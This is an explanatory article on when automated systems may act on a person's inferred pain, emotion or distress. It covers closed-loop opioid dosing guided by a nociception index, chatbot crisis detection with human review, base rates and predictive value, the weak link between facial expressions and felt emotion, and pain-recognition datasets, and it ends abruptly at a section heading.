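# When may a machine act on a person's inferred pain, emotion or distress?

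## What it means for a machine to act on an inferred state

Some machines estimate how a person feels, or what the person's nervous system is doing, and then act on that estimate. They use signals such as heartbeat, facial movement, brain activity or written text. They may give a dose of a drug, deliver an electrical pulse, message a relative or stop a car. Anaesthetists, psychiatrists, car makers and chatbot companies have all built such systems, mostly without reference to one another's work.

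At the University Hospital of Lille, in France, a computer has controlled the infusion of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, in anaesthetised patients during burn surgery. The computer tracks an index of nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli. When the index worsens, it raises the infusion rate without waiting for an anaesthetist to approve the change. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with manual dosing in 52 patients.

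The other example is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) gives an estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with it. Software scans conversations for signs that a user may be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can send a short message to a friend or relative the user has nominated if the software flags a conversation and human reviewers agree.

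Both machines infer the state they respond to, the pump's computer from a heartbeat and the chatbot's monitor from typed words. When is such an estimate good enough for the system to act by itself, and when should the system alert a human instead?

### The chain from state to action

Both systems have the same five links, and any one can fail while the other four work. The first is a state, in most of these systems an internal one that only the person experiences directly. A proxy signal stands for the state, software turns the signal into an estimate, a decision rule turns the estimate into a choice, and the choice becomes an action.

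Problems can start with the choice of which state to infer. The Lille computer targets nociception, which can occur without felt pain, and a patient under general anaesthesia presumably feels none. A hospital that applied the same index to awake patients would be using it to infer pain instead, and nothing on the screen would show the change. The chatbot's target state is also loosely defined. OpenAI's launch announcement describes the trigger as talk of self-harm, while its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describes it as talk of suicide. Not everyone who self-harms wants to die, so the two descriptions cover different people.

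The proxy can also fail. The Lille system uses heart rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats. Unchecked nociception activates the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for threat. Adequate pain relief lets the calming, parasympathetic branch predominate, which produces rapid variation in the time between beats. The inference fails when something else controls the heartbeat. Hureau and colleagues excluded patients with pacemakers, abnormal heart rhythms, known disorders of the autonomic nervous system, or diabetes that had damaged their blood vessels. Text can also fail as a proxy, because a novelist drafting a scene can describe distress without feeling it, and a person in real danger may type nothing about it.

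The software computes an estimate from the proxy. In Lille this is the Analgesia Nociception Index, or ANI, a number from 0 to 100 on which values above 50 indicate that parasympathetic activity predominates. Each reading comes from 64 seconds of heartbeat, and the monitor displds two running averages, one over 120 seconds and one over 240. Electrical noise can corrupt a reading, so the monitor keeps only readings with good signal quality. Delay is harder to remove, because a four-minute average takes much longer to reflect a surgeon's cut than the cut itself takes. To address this, the designers had the computer also track how steeply the 120-second average is falling.

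The decision rule in Lille is designed to keep the slower average between 50 and 75. It raises the infusion rate by 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute if that average is below 50 and dropping steeply, and lowers the rate by the same amount if the average is above 75 and still rising. A steep drop in the faster average to below 50 triggers a ten-second burst of extra drug. A rule like this can do harm even when the estimate is right, such as by adding opioid while the patient's blood pressure is collapsing. A separate set of rules therefore overrides it and stops the infusion if systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg or the heart rate falls below 45 beats a minute.

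The last step is the action, which may not match the decision. A pump can deliver more or less than the software ordered, and the effect of a dose varies between patients and in the same patient over time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), lists these among the hazards that makers of closed-loop devices should analyse. A closed-loop device measures, acts, measures the result and adjusts its next action. The effect of the chatbot's action is less predictable than a drug's because it depends on who receives the message and what they do about it. OpenAI cautions in its sample notice that the system's reading may not reflect what the person "is feeling at this moment".

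The FDA guidance divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm, and an actuator such as a pump. It counts both the raw signal and the software that turns the signal into an estimate as part of the sensor. For systems that act on pain, emotion or distress, it helps to distinguish the signal from the estimate, and both from the person's actual state. If a pacemaker is setting the heartbeat, for example, heart rate may not reflect the patient's pain, and a pump that delivers exactly the ordered dose won't protect the patient from a wrong estimate.

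### Four degrees of automation

How much a broken link matters depends on what stands between the estimate and the person. The standard way of describing this comes from the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who in 2000 split the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Systems that act on inferred states automate the first two stages almost entirely. During surgery, for example, software computes heart rate variability. The systems differ in the last two stages, where four degrees of automation are enough to sort them.

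- Alert a human. The machine raises a flag and a person decides what to do about it. ChatGPT's monitoring software works this way when it passes a conversation to trained reviewers, who decide whether the trusted contact should receive a message.
- Recommend an action. The machine, or a protocol tied to its reading, specifies a step and a human carries it out. Sabourdin, Burey and colleagues (2022), in *Analgesia Nociception Index-Guided Remifentanil versus Standard Care during Propofol Anesthesia*, tested a protocol of this sort in a trial with 80 women having gynaecological surgery. In the guided group, the target concentration of remifentanil moved in fixed steps of 0.5 nanograms per millilitre every five minutes, according to the ANI.
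- Act unless a human objects. The Lille computer changes the infusion rate itself, while a screen shows the index, blood pressure and heart rate to an anaesthetist who can switch the automatic mode off.
- Act alone. OpenAI began in 2025 to route some conversations to a slower "reasoning" model when its software detects signs of acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The software makes the switch itself.

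Automatic action, which a system carries out without a human approving that instance, covers both of the last two degrees. These are harder to separate than they seem. At one level of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used, the human has a fixed time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. The Lille anaesthetist has less opportunity to object, because the drug is already flowing when the change appears on the screen, and another change can follow ten seconds later. With a median of 57 rate changes per patient, the anaesthetist can realistically object to the automatic mode but hardly to a single dose. If the supervisor leaves the room, the system is acting alone, regardless of how its manual describes it.

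Different actions within one product can also be automated to different degrees. OpenAI lets software change the model that answers a distressed user, which does little harm if the software is wrong. It requires human review before anyone outside the conversation is told about the distress, a disclosure that can't be undone. Before this review, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT automatically tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. A user whom the software has misread will therefore see that message even if the reviewers later dismiss the flag.

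### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose software monitors one million chatbot users for suicidal intent in a given week. The base rate is how common that state is among the people monitored. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If we take that as the base rate, 1,500 of the million users are in that state.

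The detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. This example assumes a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which are generous compared with results from a related task, using machine learning to predict suicide and hospital-treated self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%. The million users then divide as follows.

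| | Suicidal | Not suicidal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,200 | 49,925 | 51,125 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 948,575 | 948,875 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 51,125 flags, 1,200 are correct. The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value, and here it is 2.3%, or about 42 false flags for every true one. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

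The low base rate is the main reason most of the flags are wrong. In a clinic where 15% of patients are suicidal, 74% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Among the million chatbot users, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.88% for half its flags to be correct. Published studies show the same drop. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reports positive predictive values of 6% to 17% at the base rates of the studies' own samples, and an estimated 0.1% for low-prevalence populations.

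A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The detector in the table classifies 95% of users correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would classify 99.85% correctly while missing every person at risk.

A designer also cannot eliminate false flags just by tightening the detector, because a stricter threshold misses more true cases. OpenAI describes this trade-off in computer science terms, using "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

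When a system outputs a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag, its calibration also matters. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the state is present. If software assigns a 20% risk to each of 1,000 people, about 200 of them should turn out to be in that state. A detector can rank people in the right order and still be badly calibrated, and one tuned in the 15% clinic would overstate the risk of nearly every chatbot user. An ANI reading is a position on a scale of parasympathetic activity, not a probability, so a reading of 40 does not mean a 60% chance of nociception. Getting a probability from it would require working out separately how often nociception accompanies each reading.

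### Why pain is unlike blood sugar

The table sorts people into "suicidal" and "not suicidal" as though somebody knew who belonged in each group. For many closed-loop devices, the true value can be known. One example in the FDA guidance is a machine that adjusts a newborn baby's oxygen supply to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood. Continuous blood sampling may be impossible in a newborn, so the machine relies on a pulse oximeter, which estimates saturation through the skin. This estimate is also a proxy, and it can be wrong, particularly at low saturations. But a laboratory can analyse a blood sample and compare the result with the oximeter reading taken at the same moment. With enough such pairs, the manufacturer can state how large the error is, in which patients and over what range. The glucose sensors used in automatic insulin delivery can likewise be checked against a blood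 test.

The FDA asks makers of closed-loop devices to establish how the measured variable relates to the variable they want to control, and to quantify the limits of that relationship. An estimate of an internal state can't be checked against a blood sample. The closest substitute is the person's own report, which is often missing where a machine would be most useful. An anaesthetised patient cannot give a report, and a suicidal person may have reasons to deny being suicidal.

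Researchers therefore measure other outcomes. Hureau and colleagues, noting "the absence of a gold standard", judged their system mainly by how much remifentanil it used, along with the stability of patients' heart rate and blood pressure. These outcomes matter in an anaesthetic, and they can show that the pump dosed the drug well. But they don't show that the index tracked nociception, because a controller might improve on manual dosing merely by making small adjustments more often.

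Research on suicide risk usually substitutes an event for the person's state. The studies behind the sensitivity and specificity figures counted deaths and hospital-treated self-harm, which records can confirm, and the meta-analysis excluded studies that relied on self-reported outcomes. Someone who was intensely suicidal for a month and told no one would count in those studies as a non-case, and a flag on that person would count as a false alarm. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is instead based on what people typed. Human review does not solve the problem, because a reviewer reads the same text that the software had. The reviewer may interpret it better, but has no second measurement to check it against, as a nurse does after pricking a diabetic patient's finger.

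## Check whether the signal tracks the emotion

Much of the software that infers emotion starts with the face and relies on a theory that the American psychologist Paul Ekman developed from the 1960s onwards. Ekman argued that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise are basic emotions. *From seeing to showing* summarises his view that people in every culture have these emotions and can recognise the facial expressions that go with them. An angry person, for instance, lowers the brows, widens the eyes and presses the lips together. Ekman accepted that expressions vary, because people hide their feelings or follow local rules about when to show them. But if a core pattern appears often enough, software can use it to infer what someone feels from camera images.

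Some of the early evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Ekman's team read them short stories about emotional events and asked them to show how their faces would look. Later, 34 American college students watched videos of nine of them and chose among six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. They did not reliably beat guessing for surprise (27%) or fear (18%). But all of these faces were posed, so they show what people believe an angry face looks like. Letting a machine act on anger requires evidence about what faces do when people are angry and not posing.

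### How often people scowl in anger

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of the theory's practical uses. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research on all six emotions. They point out that reading a face is a reverse inference. Most experiments measure how often angry people scowl, but a detector needs the probability that a scowling person is angry.

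The review sets four tests that a scowl must pass to count as a sign of anger. Reliability, or sensitivity, means that angry people usually scowl. Specificity means that people who are not angry seldom do. Generalisability means that both results hold up in other studies, settings and populations, and validity means that independent evidence shows the people counted as angry really were. The cut-offs for reliability and specificity come from earlier work: 70% to 90% is strong evidence, 40% to 69% moderate and 20% to 39% weak.

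The review's main evidence on reliability is a meta-analysis by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which pooled 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The facial expression predicted for an emotion appeared in 22% of episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Where studies measured intensity, the correlation between the expression and the emotion averaged 0.31. Both averages are weak by the review's cut-offs. Field studies gave similar results. In one, only eight of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced the eye-wrinkling smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time.

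Barrett has given several figures for how often people scowl when angry. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes her as saying about 25% of the time, and Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%. Her opinion article for Scientific American, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives about 35% and counts partial scowls. All three figures fall in the weak range, so the differences matter little to a buyer.

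How often people scowl when they are not angry matters far more, but there is no pooled figure for it. Barrett and colleagues list specificity as unknown for adults' spontaneous expressions, because most studies did not report how often an expression appeared without the matching emotion.

The share of scowls that signal anger depends heavily on this number. A hypothetical camera detects scowls without error over 2,000 moments in an office. People are angry in 100 of those moments and, at 35%, scowl in 35 of them. If they also scowl in 1% of the other 1,900 moments, the camera detects 19 scowls unrelated to anger, and 65% of all scowls are angry ones. If they scowl in 10% of those other moments, it detects 190 unrelated scowls, and the share falls to 16%. The 10% rate may well be closer to the truth in an office, because people scowl when they concentrate. In both cases the camera misses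 65 of the 100 angry moments.

Generalisability is hard to judge because researchers have hardly studied it. The review found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Psychologists had instead asked people in such societies to interpret photographs, and the answers depended heavily on the method. People tend to agree with Ekman's theory when they choose from a short list of emotion words, but mostly don't when they answer in their own words. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed gasp, supposedly a sign of fear, as a threat to attack.

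The validity test is circular, and this problem affects the whole field. A researcher must already know who is angry to learn what angry faces look like, and no bodily or brain measurement can establish that. Researchers therefore assume that a situation produces the emotion, ask observers, or ask the participants. Barrett and colleagues conclude that all the resulting accuracy figures measure agreement between judgements, and they advise readers to read "accuracy" as "agreement". A person's own report is also a judgement, and some people struggle to put their feelings into words, but it remains the closest substitute for a direct check.

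### Heart rate and sweat

Bodily sensors seem to offer an alternative to reading faces, since few people can fake a heartbeat. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in healthy adults and recorded the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and breathing. They looked for a "fingerprint", a bodily pattern that accompanies one emotion and no other.

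The team found average increases on 59.4% of the bodily measures across the emotions, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. The bodily effects of a single emotion also varied between studies. This variation was moderate to substantial for 54% of the pooled effects, and the method of inducing the emotion, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of it.

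An earlier review by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig is more encouraging. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* reports that Kreibig examined 134 studies and found that anger tends to affect the body in a consistent way, raising heart rate and lowering heart rate variability. This is evidence that the response is reliable, but not that it is specific to anger, because the same changes can have other causes. The Lille computer, for instance, treats low heart rate variability as a sign of nociception, so anger might produce the same reading in an awake patient.

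More detailed measurement may track emotion better. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports bodily states that clustered more during some emotional film clips than others. However, everyone saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue may have produced some of the pattern. The participants were also healthy older adults, most of them highly educated and white.

The evidence is better for broader claims. Psychologists often describe feelings on two scales, valence (from negative to positive) and arousal (from calm to excited). According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance follows arousal more than it follows any named emotion, and heart rate is more closely tied to valence. A wristband maker therefore has better evidence for selling a skin conductance reading as "arousal" than as "fear". But a system that acts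 on arousal alone has to be safe for someone who is excited rather than distressed.

### What the review's critics say

Ekman's side had been objecting to Barrett's arguments for years before the 2019 review. After she wrote about them in the New York Times in 2014, Ekman and Keltner replied that the article sought to undermine the science of universal expressions and that such disagreements belong in scientific journals. (Dacher Keltner is a psychologist at Berkeley.)

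In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), a later version of their meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average effect of only 0.13 among studies that scored complete expressions muscle by muscle. They concluded that emotions and their predicted expressions have no meaningful association. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) disputes that reading of their data. It argues that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three-quarters of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology.

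I think both sides can be right here, because they are answering different questions.

An effect that is large by the standards of social psychology, where most effects are small, can still be of little use for judging one person. A correlation of 0.31 means the emotion accounts for about 10% of the variation in the expression. That is enough to show that expressions are related to feelings, but far too little to justify acting on a single facial expression.

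Other critics argue that the six emotions were always too crude. Keltner, Alan Cowen and two colleagues proposed in 2019 that people have more than 20 expressions, using the voice and body as well as the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* supports a richer scheme. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported at least 21 varieties of emotional experience. Their facial movements predicted the average experience of each video with "remarkable accuracy", and the movements had largely the same meaning across cultures.

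This result is an average, which limits what a designer can take from it. If 50 people watch a clip and most laugh, their combined expressions are a good guide to whether the clip is funny, but they don't show which viewer was bored or which one laughed out of politeness. The same study found high variability between individuals, and differences in what they felt accounted for only part of it. A film studio can work with averages, but a system that sedates, stops or reports somebody acts on one person at a time.

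Another reply is that weak signals call for better instruments. In a commentary published alongside the 2019 review, Jessica Tracy of the University of British Columbia and her co-authors propose measuring voice, head and body movements together with the face, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* adds that sensitive cameras may detect patterns that human eyes miss. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend recording many signals at once, including information about the situation, and studying each person over time. A grimace can look like pain in a close-up and like triumph on a runner crossing the finish line, so a system that knows about the race can interpret it better. It is still disputed whether anyone has built a system that is good enough.

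### Who supplied the labels

A developer trains an emotion model on labelled recordings, then tests it on other labelled recordings. The labels usually come from observers, who watch or listen and write down what they think the person feels. In that case, a high test score shows that the model agrees with observers.

Suppose a company tests a distress detector on 100 recorded calls to a helpline. Hired listeners mark each call "distressed" or "not distressed", and the model matches them on 90 calls, so the company advertises 90% accuracy. Someone then asks the callers whether they were distressed and finds that the listeners were right about 70 of them. The model could be right about as few as 60 callers, if the listeners were right in all ten cases where it disagreed with them, or as many as 80, if they were wrong in all ten. If the disagreements fell at random, the model would be right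 about 66 callers (63 where it matched a correct label and 3 where it differed from a wrong one). Training the model to match the listeners on every call would raise its advertised accuracy to 100%, but it would be right about only 70 of the callers.

Observers' labels have other weaknesses. Barrett's Scientific American article describes a study of more than six million internet videos in which raters could choose only emotion words such as "angry", not physical descriptions such as "scowling". Nobody could check what the people in the videos felt. Labels also depend on what the observer has just seen. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, people who saw mostly scowling faces became less ready to call a face "upset". Someone who labels angry complaint calls all day may likewise become less ready to label a caller angry.

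The choice of recordings can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, researchers typically pick films, music or stories that separate the emotions as clearly as possible. Ordinary life has many more mixed and mild cases.

### How current models do on felt emotion

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured the gap directly. They trained speech and text models on podcast recordings labelled by observers, then tested them on two other collections in which the speakers had also rated their own valence and activation (their term for arousal). As far as the researchers know, these are the only two audio collections with self-reports on those scales.

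In one of them, MuSE, people spoke unscripted monologues of about two minutes and rated their feelings right afterwards. In the other, IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and later rated themselves while watching the recordings. The scores below are concordance correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Collection | Scale | Model input | Score against observers | Score against speakers |
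| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSE | Activation | Audio | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE | Valence | Text | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP | Activation | Audio | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP | Valence | Audio | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On MuSE, the audio model agreed moderately well with observers about how excited the speakers were (activation), but had almost no agreement with the speakers themselves. The observers' own agreement with the speakers was also about zero, so a model that copied the observers perfectly would have failed too. The model agreed with speakers much better on IEMOCAP, which El-Tawil and colleagues attribute partly to the delay before the actors rated themselves. Actors who watch themselves on video are in much the same position as an observer, so a vendor who collects self-reports this way will get a more flattering result.

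Large language models did not close the gap. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, working from transcripts without further training, scored 0.34 on valence and 0.04 on activation in MuSE. The models in the study are all small compared with the best systems of late 2026, and none saw faces, so their scores are a poor guide to the technology's limits. The scores do show how far performance can fall when the standard is speakers' own ratings instead of observers' ratings.

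The study also found that valence scores rose sharply when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them personally. On the MuSE monologues with the highest personal significance, gpt-oss-20B reached 0.8, while scores on those with low significance were near zero. If this holds up, a system could learn to recognise when it has enough evidence and stay silent otherwise. But the same language model had estimated the significance of each sample, and the researchers checked only a random 10% of those estimates by hand. Another team would need to repeat the result with human ratings before anyone designed a product around it.

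Newer systems use more than one of these signals. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) surveys models that combine text, images and sound, and *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) follows the move from fixed lists of emotions to open vocabularies. Both changes address criticisms of older systems, but a model that can label someone "wistful" instead of only "sad" may still have learned that label from an observer.

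*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) makes a bolder claim in its subtitle, that a multimodal model "reveals the brain's geometry of emotion more accurately than human self-reports". This geometry is a map of how emotions relate to one another, such as whether fear is closer to anger or to surprise. A model could map these relationships very well and still be unable to tell whether a particular patient is afraid now, and only the ability to tell that would justify acting on the patient.

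### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A detector that performs well on average can still perform badly for one group. Suppose 5% of the people in a test belong to one ethnic minority, and the detector is correct for 60% of them and 92% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still about 90%. A narrow sample can hide such a gap completely. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* studied a mostly white group, so it cannot establish whether the same bodily patterns hold for people of other races.

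Culture affects both how people show emotion and how others read it. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, the Japanese participants made many expressions more subtly than the North Americans and Europeans did. A detector with a threshold set using people in Chicago could therefore miss more cases in Osaka, even if the expressions mean the same thing in both cities.

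Age affects how faces show emotion, most obviously in infancy. Barrett and colleagues cite research that compared 19 proposed infant expressions of negative emotion with the adult versions and found only three that matched. Software built for adult faces should not be used to interpret a baby's without separate evidence, and babies can't be asked how they feel, which is the usual check.

A buyer also needs separate evidence that the software works for autistic people. In one of the most widely used tests in autism research, according to Barrett and colleagues, people match photographs of eyes to words for mental states. That test measures how well autistic people read other people's faces, so a buyer can't use it to judge how well software reads theirs. If observers tend to misread autistic people's faces, software trained on those observers' labels could make the same mistake and record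 someone in distress as calm.

### What a buyer should ask for

A seller should be able to name the state that the product detects and say who decided, in the test data, that the state was present. If the product claims to measure felt emotion, the people in the recordings should have reported their own emotions at the time. If observers supplied the labels, the output should be described as "looks distressed to an observer". That may be enough for a hospital to send a nurse to look, but it is weak support for giving a dose automatically.

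The buyer should then ask for:

- Sensitivity and specificity against those self-reports. The non-cases should include the states most likely to cause confusion in the intended setting, such as concentration in an office or breathlessness on a ward.
- The number of people and episodes behind each figure. If a detector catches 16 of 20 reported episodes, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.
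- Results from the place where the system will run, with spontaneous behaviour and the usual lighting, noise and camera angles. In a 2017 competition that Barrett and colleagues describe, programs that merely identified facial movements fell below 83% accuracy on everyday images, from above 90% under ideal laboratory conditions.
- Separate results for each group the system will monitor, including groups defined by race, age, culture and autism, with enough people in each to detect a serious difference.
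- A comparison with something simpler. If knowing that a patient is about to have surgery predicts fear as well as the camera does, the camera adds nothing.
- Results for individuals over several days, since a system can rank people correctly on average and still misread the same person every time.

Few sellers will have all of this, because self-reports are scarce and expensive to collect. Before switching on any automatic action, a buyer can collect some by running the detector silently and asking people at random moments how they feel. The moments need to be random because a buyer who asks only when the detector raises a flag would learn how many flags were wrong, but nothing about the people it missed.

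## Check whether the signal tracks the pain

Pain ought to be easier to check than anger or fear, because nurses may already record a patient's pain score several times in a shift, which gives researchers far more self-reports to test software against. Yet much of the research relies on other labels, such as the strength of an electric shock or the opinion of an observer. An accuracy of 90% could therefore mean that the software matches the patient's own report, the strength of the shock or the observer's opinion, depending on the label used.

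### Pain without nociception, and the reverse

Most researchers use the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) definition, which was revised in 2020. It defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies tissue damage or the threat of it, or that feels like one that does (quoted in Andersen, 2021, *This is not the end*). According to an accompanying note, listed in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, pain and nociception are different phenomena, and activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain.

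The Lille computer responds to nociception in patients who presumably feel no pain. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists conditions, including fibromyalgia and chronic migraine, in which people feel pain without any demonstrable damage to the body. Even a perfect nociception detector would raise a false alarm for pain in an anaesthetised patient, and it could miss people with these conditions. Anaesthetists can accept the false alarms because their monitors only have to guide drugs during surgery, but staff treating pain on a ward can't accept either error.

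Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage and then permits exceptions, so a patient can claim to be in pain while an observer finds nothing to account for it. In its notes, however, the IASP asks clinicians to respect a person's report of pain. If software and a patient disagree about whether the patient is in pain, the software should therefore normally be considered wrong.

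*Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods for Physiological Signals for Heat-Based Pain Recognition* calls self-report the current gold standard for measuring pain, but acknowledges major drawbacks. Patients usually rate their pain from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Attention, anxiety and the wish to please can all shift the rating, and one person's 6 may be another's 4. Comparing a person's ratings with their own earlier ones removes some of this variation, which matters for the hospital study described below.

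### When the patient can't answer

The IASP's original definition, from 1979, partly relied on people describing their pain. *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* quotes a 1996 complaint that it therefore did not apply to newborns, people with dementia or people in a coma. Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024), in *Terminology matters*, similarly argue that newborns have not had time to learn the word "pain", which a note to that definition says people learn through injuries in early life. The 2020 revision removed the reliance on description, and its notes treat speech as one of several behaviours that can express pain.

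Clinicians rely on those other behaviours when a patient can't give a number. *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* reports the view of Murat Aydede, a philosopher, that facial expressions and similar behaviour would probably be enough to detect pain in the clinic. Several scales turn such behaviour into a number:

- For infants and young children, the FLACC scale scores the face, legs, activity, crying and how easily an adult can console the child. Each item gets 0 to 2 points.
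- For people with dementia, the Abbey Pain Scale covers six items, among them vocal sounds, facial expression and changes in behaviour, and sorts the total into no, mild, moderate or severe pain.
- For sedated patients in intensive care, the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool scores facial expression, body movement, muscle tension and whether the patient is fighting the ventilator.

An observer can score all of these consistently and still be wrong about what the patient feels. The problem is worst in patients with severe disorders of consciousness. As *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process* explains, experiencing pain requires consciousness, and doctors may not know whether such a patient is conscious. A grimace could be a reflex. Even software that perfectly matches an observation scale is subject to this uncertainty, so its accuracy figure measures agreement with observers,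 as accuracy figures for emotion do.

### Scoring a face for pain

Faces have received the most attention. Paul Ekman, whose theory of basic emotions underlies much emotion software, also developed the Facial Action Coding System with Wallace Friesen. It breaks expressions into numbered muscle movements, and trained coders grade the strength of most of them from 0 to 5. In 2008 the researchers Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon combined six of these movements into a pain score:

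pain score = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening, whichever is stronger) + (nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising, whichever is stronger) + eye closure

Eye closure adds 0 or 1, so the total runs from 0 to 16. Someone who scores 3 for the brows, 2 for the cheeks, 4 for the eyelids, 0 for the nose and 1 for the lip, with closed eyes, would have a total of 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9. But a person squinting into the sun also lowers the brows and tightens the eyelids, and can easily reach 5.

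Prkachin and Solomon recorded patients with shoulder pain as they moved the sore arm, so the pain was real, although the examiners chose when to provoke it. Their team later released video of 25 such patients, and many developers trained software on it using the facial score as the label. Software that reproduces the score is useful because coding faces by hand is slow, but it hasn't been trained to estimate how much the shoulder hurt. More than four-fifths of the video frames score zero, so a program that always gave a score of zero would be right most of the time.

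Other researchers cause pain in a laboratory and use the strength of the stimulus as the label. In BioVid, the best-known dataset of this kind, German researchers pressed a heated plate against the arms of healthy volunteers while recording their faces, skin conductance, heartbeat and muscle activity. They set four temperatures for each person, from the point where heat began to hurt to the most the person would tolerate.

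AI4Pain, a newer collection from the University of Canberra, uses electric pulses to the forearm and hand. "Low pain" is the weakest pulse a participant called painful, and "high pain" is the strongest one the participant could bear. The 65 participants had no chronic pain and took no regular medication. Developers train their software on 41 participants, tune it on 12 and test it on the other 12, so no one's data is used for both training and testing.

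*ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used AI4Pain to test software that divides each face into quarters before analysing it. The software chose between no, low and high pain and was right 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This was the best result among the systems the paper compared on the same test. Using only the lower-left quarter of the face gave nearly the same accuracy, 55.7%.

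### Sweat, pulse and breathing in the laboratory

Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system activates the sweat glands. Pulse sensors shine light into the skin to measure changes in blood volume, which reflect the heartbeat and the tightness of small blood vessels. Both signals can be measured without a view of the face, but they also respond to things other than pain. Gkikas, Kyprakis and Tsiknakis (2025), in *Multi-Representation Diagrams for Pain Recognition*, note that researchers also use skin conductance as an index of stress and emotion.

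The same three researchers also tried breathing, in *Efficient Pain Recognition via Respiration Signals* (2025), and set their result beside those of other AI4Pain entries. Combined with the comparison in *ReFace*, the best test results for each kind of signal look like this:

| Signal | Accuracy on no, low and high pain |
| --- | --- |
| Facial video | 56.0% |
| Facial video with light-based brain imaging | 55.7% |
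| Skin conductance | 55.2% |
| Skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen | 54.9% |
| Light-based brain imaging | 53.7% |
| Breathing | 42.2% |

Systems that combined signals from the face, the skin and the brain did only about as well as the best single signals.

The results also vary greatly depending on who is tested. The breathing software scored about 72% on the 12 participants used for tuning and 42% on the 12 used for testing, while *ReFace* rose from 45% to 56%. Some drop after tuning is normal, because developers choose the settings that suit the people they tune on. But because scores swung this much in both directions, a test on a dozen people can establish little. One skin-conductance system reached 78% during tuning, but that doesn't establish that it would do as well on other people.

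### An EEG monitor "fit for continuous bedside use"

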